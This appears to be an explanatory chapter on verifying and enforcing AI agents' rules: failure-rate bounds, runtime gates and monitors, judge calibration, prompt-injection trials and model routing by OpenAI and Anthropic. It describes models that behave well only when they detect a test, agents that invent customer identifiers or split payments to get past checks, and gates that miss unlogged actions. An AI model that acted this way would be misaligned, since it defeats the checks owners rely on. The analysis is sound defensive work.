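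Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that carried out 100 million actions a day would fail about 100 times daily. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would cover a million miles without failing about 37% of the time, so the conclusion has only about 63% confidence.

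Developers can establish lower miss rates by combining checks. If two checks each miss at most one harmful action in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action at most once in a million. Each check then needs about 3,000 trials on harmful actions without a miss, instead of 3 million. But the misses may not be independent, because the same forged invoice may well fool two models that learned from much the same text.

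### Why the bound can lapse

In this calculation, *p* is the failure rate under test conditions, which may differ from the rate in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Fraudsters cause a similar problem because they look for mistakes the assistant makes rather than sending it a random sample of invoices. The trials may also not be independent. A million versions of one invoice with different names and amounts provide much less evidence than a million unrelated invoices.

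The bound can also fail because some models can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model fails once in ten million actions when it detects a test and once in a thousand otherwise. It has about a 74% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. The developer would report a rate below one in a million for a system that fails a thousand times that often in use, and running more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

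Developers can choose their test cases more systematically. Tuan and Sanyal generate them from a structured description of an industry's rules. At a Vietnamese bank, their simulation showed that an agent had missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a faulty setting stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. They report that, in a pilot with 1,800 test scenarios and 125 regulatory requirements, their method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented users. About half of the requirements were still untested, and the method's advantage over simply asking a model for scenarios was not statistically reliable.

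### Checking the rules themselves

Rules, like code, can contain mistakes. Suppose the owner of an AI assistant forbids it to send any customer more than 50 emails a day, forgetting an older rule that stops it at 20. The 50-email rule can never apply. That mistake is harmless, but if a typing error stops an important rule from ever applying, the owner may rely on protection that isn't there. It would help to have a program that checks the rules before deployment and reports any that can never block anything.

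Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether each is at zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that applies only if a particular program eventually stops. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, which makes the question *undecidable*. A checker could still give the right answer for many individual rule sets, and a gate could still apply the rules during use by looking at the current counts.

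The question becomes decidable for a narrower class of rules, in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. Once a recipient's total for the day passes $5,000, the exact amount no longer affects the rule's result, so the checker can treat all totals above the limit as one case. The checker also needs to follow only one recipient, because the rule applies to each recipient separately and in the same way. This leaves a finite number of cases to search. The search can be slow, but the memory it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the rule set.

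Caps, quotas and a ban on sending anything after the owner withdraws access belong to this class, so the developer can check R1 and R2 this way. R1 also needs a trusted clock to mark the days. A rule that a customer's refunds must never exceed their payments falls outside the class because it compares two counters. The owner could replace it with a fixed cap on refunds, which is cruder but easier to check. Even when a rule can be checked, the check can't establish whether it is the rule the owner meant to write.

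### Sorting R1 to R6

| Requirement | What advance work can settle | What remains for use |
|---|---|---|
| R1, daily limit | The rule, the code that applies it and a cap at the bank | Keeping the day's total and a reliable clock |
| R2, nothing sent after withdrawal | The rule, and a login that stops working on withdrawal | Recording the withdrawal when it happens |
| R3, no personal data to unapproved recipients | All of it, if the mail server refuses every unapproved recipient; otherwise an estimate of the judge's errors | Judging each email to somebody new |
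| R4, a confirmation after every payment | A proof that the payment code keeps trying until it sends one | Whether the mail service recovers after a failure |
| R5, comparable customers alike | Tests on pairs of customers whom somebody has called comparable | Deciding who is comparable, and pairs unlike those in the tests |
| R6, nothing the owner would object to | Limits on how much harm some actions can do | Nearly everything else |

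The developer can prove that the payment code meets R4, even though R4 is not a safety property, by reasoning about everything the code might do in future and assuming that the mail service eventually works.

For R6, the owner can at least limit the cost of a mistake. With a cap at the bank and a fixed list of ten suppliers, payments can total at most $50,000 a day, and the owner can reduce that by lowering the cap or shortening the list. No similar limit exists for the harm that one allowed email can do to a grieving family.

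## What an automatic runtime check can enforce

While the print shop's assistant is running, a gate can block a payment or an email before it is sent. Some requirements have a form that no gate can enforce, however accurate its checks are. Others have a form that a gate can enforce, but the gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists treat a run of a program as a sequence of steps, and a *property* as the set of runs that are acceptable. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad event, and a *liveness property* requires some good event to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P, there is a number i such that

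σᵢ followed by β violates P, for every β

where σᵢ is the first i steps of the run and β is any way of continuing it. In other words, once the violation has happened, nothing that comes later can put it right. P is a liveness property if, for every finite record α,

α followed by β satisfies P, for some β

so it is never too late to comply.

R1, the daily payment limit, is a safety property. Once a recipient has been paid $5,600 on a day with a $5,000 limit, nothing the assistant does later can remove the violation from the record. R2 is also a safety property, because the first message after the owner withdraws access violates it permanently. So is R3, which is violated when an email with personal data goes to an unapproved recipient, even though it may take a judge to recognise such an email. R4, which sets no deadline, is a liveness property.

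Some requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Pay this invoice, but not before the owner approves it" forbids payment before approval (safety) and requires payment eventually (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property, so we can ask of any requirement which part a gate might enforce.

"First come, first served" is a safety property in the formal sense, because the bad event it rules out is serving one request while an earlier one is still waiting. This is partly why Chopra could offer it as a checkable substitute for fairness.

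### Monitors that can only stop a program

Fifteen years later, Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a program step by step and can do nothing except stop it.

His argument has three parts. First, the monitor observes only one run, so the requirement must classify each run as acceptable or unacceptable without reference to other runs. Second, the monitor can't observe future steps. It must reject an unacceptable record even if later steps might repair it, because the program might stop before then. Third, the monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never act. Any requirement that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

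Schneider describes such monitors as simple machines that move between states. In one of his examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A similar monitor for R2 would start in the state "access active" and move, when the owner withdraws access, to "access withdrawn", which has no permitted move for sending a message. A monitor for R1 would also need a running total for each recipient.

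The converse of the theorem is false, since there are safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because time continues to pass.

This affects R4, because the obvious fix is to add a deadline. "A confirmation follows every payment within an hour" is a safety property, and a monitor can report exactly when the assistant breaks it. But a gate still can't enforce it, because if the mail service is down, blocking the assistant's other actions won't send the confirmation. The deadline is useful mainly because the system can alert the owner if no confirmation has been sent after fifty minutes.

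A monitor also has to see every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it. If the print shop's assistant can share documents from a cloud drive, a gate that checks only email will not enforce R2.

### Why a gate cannot enforce R4

A monitor can enforce more if it can hold actions back and release them later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call such monitors *edit automata*, and Ray uses R4 to show what they add. An edit automaton holds each payment until the assistant issues the confirmation, then releases both, so no payment goes through without a confirmation.

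This works only if payments can be delayed, because a gate in Ray's sense must decide about each action when the agent proposes it, and a payment that has gone through can't be taken back. Ray also requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning that it never lets a violation through, and *transparent*, meaning that it never blocks or changes anything in a run that complies. Without transparency, a gate could enforce R4 simply by blocking every payment.

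No gate can meet both conditions for R4. When the assistant proposes a payment, a later confirmation could still make the run comply, so a transparent gate has to let the payment through. But the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't undo the payment.

Ray proves a general version of this. If a gate always receives correct answers to its queries about each action, it can be sound and transparent for a requirement exactly when the requirement is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to detect every violation. Letting the gate rewrite actions, for example by deleting a date of birth from an email, can make its interventions less disruptive but doesn't let it enforce any new requirements. Ray says the same about passing blocked actions to a person, but only if that person's answer is always safe. Ray makes no claim about people who make mistakes.

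The print shop could still use this idea by holding each payment until the assistant has drafted the confirmation. That would prevent some failures, but the email could fail after the bank has paid, so the developer would still need the proof that the payment code keeps retrying.

### Why a gate cannot enforce R5

Schneider's first condition excludes requirements that compare several runs. His example is information flow, meaning what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour. Suppose a competitor asks the print shop whether a certain firm has a catalogue on order, and the assistant replies that it can't discuss other customers. The reply reveals nothing if the assistant would have said the same without an order, but it reveals the order if the assistant would otherwise have said "no". A monitor that sees only this conversation can't tell which is true, because the reply is the same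 in both cases. Clarkson and Schneider later called requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*.

R5 is a requirement of this kind because whether a threat of debt collection is unfair depends on what a comparable customer received or would have received. If the assistant handles each customer in a separate run, the gate has access to only one side of the comparison. The owner could give the gate a shared record of all reminders, and once somebody had defined "comparable", the gate could compare customers in it. But the record would not show whether the assistant would have been gentler with the same customer under a different surname.

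A gate can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the requirement, and Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing information flow work this way. The owner of the print shop could allow only one standard letter for each stage of lateness, such as a friendly reminder at 30 days and a firmer one at 60. The gate could then check each letter without looking at any other customer. But the assistant could no longer go easier on a customer who has been in hospital, and the rule would do nothing about unequal discounts or delivery times.

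### Rules that span several steps

Many rules for agents are safety properties that depend on what happened several steps earlier. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving car software. An agent estimates how the car's camera has moved and uses the estimate to mark moving objects in the video. The rules require it to validate the estimate before using it. In one recorded run, it validated only the final output, which passed because its format was correct. Each call looked acceptable on its own, but the result depended on an unvalidated estimate.

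VIGIL, a runtime monitor, turns an agent's calls so far into a list of facts and the written rules into logical constraints on those facts. A solver, a program that checks whether constraints can all hold at once, then determines whether the next call would break a rule. If it would, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the step responsible. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alerts were correct. The solver's logic is exact, so the errors presumably come mostly from translating plain-English rules and messy records into constraints and facts.

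The theoretical results apply here too. VIGIL can block a call if a required earlier step, such as validation, hasn't happened. When a rule requires a later step, as R4 does, VIGIL can check compliance only at the end of the run, which is too late to prevent a violation.

Such a monitor also depends on complete and accurate records. Li and colleagues assume that the record of tool calls is complete, and VIGIL cannot detect anything a script does without producing a call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which studies this kind of monitoring on recorded runs, treats reliable information about where data came from as a prerequisite for rules about an agent's history. For example, the print shop could allow payments only to bank details from its own supplier file. If the record wrongly lists that file as the source of bank details that came from an email, the gate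 will approve the fraudulent payment.

### When the check relies on a judge

For R3, and for most requirements that depend on meaning, the gate has to rely on a judge's scores. Ray's work on this is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but part of it applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a long-established result in statistics. For any given information and maximum miss rate, there is a lowest false-alarm rate that any rule or combination of rules can achieve. Beyond that point, only more information can reduce both errors.

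More information never makes the best possible test worse, but a particular judge may fail to use it. Ray tested whether judges use information about where an instruction came from, using 123 pairs of proposed actions. The action and instruction were identical within each pair, but in one version the instruction came from the user and in the other, unauthorised version it came from untrusted material that the agent had read. A judge that ignored the source would pick out the unauthorised version half the time. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. A related model with 7 billion parameters did so in 97%.

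A judge's miss rate can also rise sharply when somebody deliberately tries to deceive it.

### Calibration can end in blocking everything

Suppose the owner decides that the gate may miss at most a fraction δ of harmful actions. Ray uses a standard method to set the threshold. The developer collects *n* examples of harmful actions, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

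k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down

and the gate blocks every action that scores at least that much. If future harmful actions resemble the examples, the average miss rate will be no higher than δ.

With 17 harmful examples and a target of 5%, (n + 1) × δ is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. There is no score in position zero, so the method blocks every action. This satisfies the guarantee because no harmful action gets through, but the assistant can no longer do any work. The developer needs at least 19 harmful examples before the method can allow any action at a 5% target. In Ray's main test, which had 35 harmful examples and used half of them at a time to set the threshold, all 23 judges blocked everything at 5%.

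At a target miss rate of 10%, one of the judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed only about 1% of harmful cases but blocked 78% of harmless ones. With so few examples, the threshold was the lowest score given to any harmful one, and most harmless cases scored at least that high. At a target of 20%, Gemma's measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the sample was too small to rule out a true rate of 26%.

The 78% is not typical of all runtime checks. The judges in that test received only short instructions, 97 ordinary and 35 malicious, without the conversation or data that would accompany them in use. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also with a 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3% of harmless calls, while a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%. The share of harmless actions blocked under a strict target depends heavily on how well the judge can separate them from harmful ones.

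Long runs make calibration harder. To keep the chance of any miss in 1,000 steps below 5%, the developer can divide the 5% equally among the steps, which leaves 0.005% for each. With fewer than 19,999 harmful examples, the method can then only block everything. Ray shows that calibrating on whole runs avoids this, but the developer then needs complete runs that resemble those in use.

### A block changes what the agent does next

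Error rates measured on a fixed list of actions don't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge. When the gate blocks an action, one system stops and the other proposes a new harmful action. More data from runs without a gate would not distinguish them, so the developer has to test the agent and the gate together.

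Ray did this with an agent that ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and carried out simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The material the agent read contained planted instructions meant to make it do something harmful, a technique known as *prompt injection*. Ray ran 949 episodes for each arrangement.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
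| Share of calls gated | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented about nine in ten successful attacks, but it also blocked 78% of all the agent's calls (the match with Gemma's false-block rate is a coincidence). This drawback is clearest in the 560 office episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. Koch warns that people will bypass runtime safety measures that destroy usability. The lighter gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its overall reduction in successful attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

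In a second experiment, Ray compared 389 matched episodes with and without each gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocks that changed what the agent did next, though some may be ordinary variation between runs.

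The same could happen in the print shop. If a gate blocks any payment above $2,000, the assistant might ask the owner, give up, or split a $3,000 bill into two payments of $1,500. The owner would welcome the question but probably not the split payment, and a test that recorded only the original proposal would not show what the assistant did next.

### How misses accumulate

Even a small miss rate matters when an agent takes many steps. Let *q* be the share of steps that are harmful, *b* the check's miss rate and *H* the number of steps. A harmful action gets through at any one step with probability *qb*, so the chance of at least one in the whole run is

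1 − (1 − qb)ᴴ

Suppose that 0.1% of steps are harmful and the miss rate is 17%, which is what Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier on a small set of real actions. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.17)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 15.6%

It rises to about 82% over 10,000 steps. To bring it down to 1% over 1,000 steps, the developer would have to reduce the miss rate from 17% to about 1%, or make harmful proposals much rarer.

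The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the rates stay constant, which is unlikely in real runs. If the assistant has misread "sort out the paper bill" as permission to change the supplier's bank details, several harmful steps may follow, and a judge that misses the first may well miss the rest for the same reason. If the average rates stay the same, this clustering usually means that fewer runs contain a miss, but those runs contain more misses. Even without independence, the chance of at least one miss can't exceed *Hqb*, which is 17% here. Feedback is a more serious problem because a block can change how often the agent proposes something harmful, and Ray says the formula does not cover feedback.

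Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, and cite a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short runs.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a check that blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents rarely finished a task safely. The study covered 2,970 episodes of simulated airline and retail customer service, using two small open models. In some episodes the agent acted directly. In others, a *verifier* examined each proposed action first, and if it rejected the action, it gave the agent a reason and a chance to revise. The same model served as both agent and verifier.

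The revision sometimes worked as intended. In one episode, an airline agent tried to change a booking without confirming who the customer was. The verifier rejected the action. The agent then apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely.

Such cases were rare. The 94% comes from the larger model on the retail tasks. With a verifier that had the retailer's written policy, that model completed 21.5% of the tasks but only 0.6% without breaking a rule. Episodes with a verifier also used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax.

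Few tasks were completed safely even without a verifier. The larger model completed none safely, and the smaller one completed 0.7% of the airline tasks and 2.6% of the retail tasks. Adding a verifier never lowered the rate of safe success, and in one setting raised it from 0.7% to 5.3%, so the results don't suggest that blocking caused the low rates. The study shows that blocking unsafe actions is not enough to make a weak agent do the job properly.

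Most of the larger model's violations in the retail tasks involved invented identifiers. One customer did not want to share personal details and asked for another way to verify the account. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues found violations of this type in 93.7% of the larger model's retail episodes. The verifier intercepted 94% of unsafe proposals, so it probably failed to recognise most of the invented identifiers as violations. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell whether an identifier came from the database. They propose a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier results, but they did not test it.

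Agents recovered from rejections less often when they also hit technical errors. Counting safe and unsafe completions together, they completed 21.3% of episodes with neither problem, 18.7% of those with rejections alone, and 7.7% of those with both. More capable models may recover better, and neither this study nor Ray's closed-loop test used an agent close in capability to the leading models of 2026.

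### Which requirements suit a runtime check

Koch offers six criteria for deciding whether to enforce a requirement at run time. The last two columns of the table apply them to R1 and R5.

| Criterion | What favours a runtime check | R1, daily limit | R5, comparable customers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Somebody must prevent the harm before the action | Yes | Partly, since a pattern may emerge only over many letters |
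| Observability | A program can see the relevant facts in advance | Yes | No, if the other customer is in a separate run |
| Clarity of the rule | The rule is exact | Yes | No |
| Judgement | The decision needs little social or ethical judgement | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Yes | Partly, since the owner can apologise and change the terms |
| Evidence | Logs can show clearly what the check did | Yes | Only for the letters, not for whether they were fair |

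The criteria, like Koch's ratings of the purchasing agent's requirements, are untested. They also mix two questions: timing and reversibility concern how badly the owner needs a check before the action, while the others mostly concern whether a check would work. R1 does well on both, but adding up the six answers would hide the conflict in a case like the third payment reminder to a dead customer's family, which breaks R6. The owner badly needs to stop that reminder before it is sent, yet the customer's death may not appear in any record, and nobody has written a rule about it.

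Koch's default is to pass ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. A runtime check can still help by finding the cases that need attention. A program could flag the third reminder to any customer who has suddenly stopped replying, without determining whether the customer has died. Many of those flags would be false alarms, but the shop can tolerate far more of them if each leads to a second look instead of a blocked email.

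## Routing a case to another model

Another model can take over a flagged case within seconds, making this the quickest way to get a second look. Many services already save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, ideally without users noticing any difference in the answers. Safety routing works in a similar way, but it switches models because of a risk of harm. It differs from refusal, in which no model does the task, and from escalation, which pauses the case.

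Safety routing takes two forms. A system can send a dangerous request to a less capable model, so that a malicious user gains less from the answer, or send a delicate request to a more careful model, so that the user gets a better answer.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and suspected hacking

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, which means roughly that it could remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

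A two-tier monitor reads users' prompts and the model's tool use and output. It combines a broad detector, tuned to miss as little as possible, with a classifier that reasons about the activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system then sends high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. At launch, the checks mostly applied to whole accounts, and OpenAI said it planned to move to checking individual requests.

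OpenAI introduced the routing before all its programs could show users a notice. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program did, and the company promised to add notices to its other programs within days. Developers could also check their request logs for the name of the model that answered. Users who thought the switch was a mistake could report it, or get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity.

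The identity check exists because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. No classifier can tell which from those words alone, but knowing who is asking helps. A verified person can still have bad intentions, so OpenAI continues to monitor verified users.

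This kind of routing makes sense only if the second model is worse at attacking computers, and the tests in the system card give conflicting results on that. On OpenAI's own set of 15 simulated break-ins, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 passed 47%. But GPT-5.2 has no recorded result on four of the 15, which count as failures in the 47%. On the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 passed seven.

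Irregular, an outside security lab, found no such gap. GPT-5.2, the older model, scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and on finding and exploiting software flaws (80% against 72%), and the two tied at 53% on evading detection. Irregular ran the models in different software, which may have affected the comparison. Still, an older model isn't necessarily much less dangerous.

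OpenAI's later arrangements rely less on automatic switching. With the two more capable versions of GPT-5.6, a suspicious request in Codex waits while another automated check runs. The user then gets either the answer or a notice that the system can't show it. According to OpenAI, the user may also be offered a retry on a faster, less capable version, and this control never switches models silently. If an account has recently sent many risky requests about hacking or biology, all its requests may get the extra check for a while, whatever the subject.

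OpenAI's approach to developers who use its specialised cyber models is closer to refusal than to routing, since it returns errors and may suspend access. *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a whole organisation can lose access if it hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day limit ends has to contact support.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback models

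In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Separate AI classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means using a model's output to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

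The user sees a notice and a label on the reply showing which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Users who think a classifier was wrong can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to narrow the safeguards.

Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 get a refusal by default for flagged requests. They have to turn on the fallback in every request (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). If the print shop's developer did this for new emails but forgot the "try again" button, a flagged email would get an answer the first time and a refusal when someone pressed the button.

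At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both harmful and harmless requests, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The rate could also vary widely between users. Most biology requests triggered the classifiers at first, so a microbiologist could see a fallback in almost every session, while a print shop might never see one.

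Anthropic chose broad classifiers to release the model sooner. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for better classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi defends the choice on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On this view, users who dislike getting Opus for 5% of their queries should compare that with getting Opus for all of them, because an unrestricted Mythos was never on offer.

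The classifiers now intervene less often. A rewrite in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, released in September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither figure measures how many harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate.

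At launch, the fallback was the latest Opus model. That rule stopped working once newer Opus models became capable enough to need their own safeguards, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes. Fable 5.2 follows the same pattern as 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model the user chose | Where a flagged cyber request goes | Where a flagged biology request goes |
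|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

Opus 5 can take biology requests because Anthropic judges it less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research projects that worry the company most. It can't serve as the fallback for flagged cyber requests, because its own go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved security teams and life-science organisations access to less restricted models.

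### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that Anthropic designed to be invisible. It applied to work on building the most advanced language models, such as designing their training systems. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without adequate safeguards.

This safeguard kept requests with Fable 5 instead of switching models. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), said that the model would keep answering but less effectively. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model read it, adjust the model's internal calculations with steering vectors, or make small changes to the model's weights through extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

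Researchers objected within hours. Their main complaint, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, was that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden restriction "appalling". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected to the policy itself because Anthropic could still use its best model for research that it was hindering elsewhere. Making the restriction visible would address the main complaint but not Howard's.

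Anthropic apologised and reversed the decision within two days of launch. Flagged requests about building advanced models would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like those about hacking and biology. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because it could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It said a visible one takes time to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. Anthropic also warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

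Anthropic is right that a notice tells an attacker that a classifier has fired. But without one, honest users wouldn't know when there was a false alarm to report, and Anthropic would have lost much of the feedback it relies on to correct its classifiers. Secretly weakening an answer can also do more damage than refusing, because a researcher may spend a week building on the poor answer instead of looking for help elsewhere.

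A developer's software receives a record of which models ran, but users see it only if the developer chooses to display it. Bricken and colleagues note that once a conversation has moved to the fallback model, later replies can come straight from that model without a new marker showing the switch. A developer who checks only for the marker would wrongly attribute those replies to Fable 5.

### Testing a product with two models inside

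Independent evaluators had the same difficulty when they ran their usual tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Some of them used Claude Code, which recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer. To score Fable 5 alone, evaluators had to search the logs and remove the tasks Opus had worked on.

Evaluators scored these fallbacks differently. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index, found that about 8% of its tasks fell back to Opus, and it published a blended score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the Opus answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

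The higher GPQA score shows what a customer gets with the fallback turned on, and the lower one shows what a developer gets without it. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would do if it answered every question. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so the same test may give a different result a month later.

The gap between the two scores is also some evidence of the value of routing, because it means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered flagged questions amounting to nearly 38% of the whole test. A student working through those questions would have lost all of that help if the system had refused them instead.

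### When routing beats refusal

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests, of which 20 are malicious and 980 are honest. A refusal costs each honest user 1 unit, which stands for the value of the help they wanted. Routing costs them only 0.2 units each, because the second model can do most of the job. Let *h* be the extra harm from each malicious request, on average, when the fallback model answers it and a refusal would have given nothing. The total costs are

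refusal: 980 × 1 = 980

routing: 980 × 0.2 + 20*h* = 196 + 20*h*

Routing is better if 196 + 20*h* is less than 980, which means that

*h* < 784 / 20 = 39.2

Routing is therefore better than refusal as long as the fallback model adds less than 39.2 units of harm per malicious request. The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. If 200 of the 1,000 flagged requests were malicious, the limit would fall to 3.2 units. A more precise classifier therefore strengthens the case for refusal, because fewer honest users would be refused.

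A severe enough disaster can push the expected harm above the limit of 39.2 even if it is very unlikely. Suppose the fallback model's answer gives each malicious request a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that does 100 million units of harm. The expected harm is then 100 units per request, which is above the limit, so refusal is better. This is a reason to refuse requests for help with biological weapons outright, whichever model receives them.

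For many other requests, *h* may be close to zero if anyone can use the fallback model directly. As thezvi points out, Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. If Fable 5 had simply refused, a malicious user could have taken the request to Opus and met the same safeguards there. Refusal would have denied honest users an answer while barely hindering the malicious user. This reasoning doesn't apply if the fallback model builds on the stronger model's unfinished work. Anthropic's system allows this when a classifier fires partway through an answer, because the fallback model continues from the text already produced.

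How much honest users lose from routing also varies. A student with a textbook question may lose nothing if Opus answers it well. Someone designing a drug may lose close to a full unit, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for that work. If each honest user loses 0.9 units from routing, the limit falls from 39.2 to 4.9. The average also doesn't show that the losses fall repeatedly on the same few professions, which is why the verification programmes matter.

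With Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without routing them to another model. This fits the comparison, because honest users lose little. They can still ask the model to explain an answer, and few need a word-for-word copy of its reasoning.

### Sending a delicate conversation to a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan for the second form of routing. ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before answering. The aim was to give the person a better reply without restricting the model's abilities.

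The router can flag possible crises on fairly weak evidence, provided that the second model handles them better, because missing a crisis is worse than raising a false alarm. A person wrongly flagged for joking about a terrible Monday waits a little longer and perhaps gets an oddly serious answer. If the router misses someone in a crisis, that person gets the ordinary model when a careful reply matters most.

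A more capable model may not handle a case better. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that its most capable model so far had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions the model receives in its chat app. Without that change, a router that sent every distressed user to the newest model would have made some conversations worse. Developers need to test the second model on the kind of conversation it will receive rather than rely on its general ability.

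It is unclear how much of the September 2025 plan is still in effect. OpenAI's help page on additional safety checks covers only hacking and biology, and it offers a retry on a faster, less capable model, whereas the plan called for switching to a slower, more capable one. The plan also provides no evidence that distressed users fare better after a switch. Testing that would require comparing similar conversations with and without a switch, preferably with clinicians judging the replies.

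The print shop could do the same on a small scale. If a customer's relative replies to an invoice with news of a death, a router could send the conversation to a model that has done well on tests with bereaved customers. The relative would then be more likely to get condolences and a question about the unfinished order than a new payment date.

### Where routing fails

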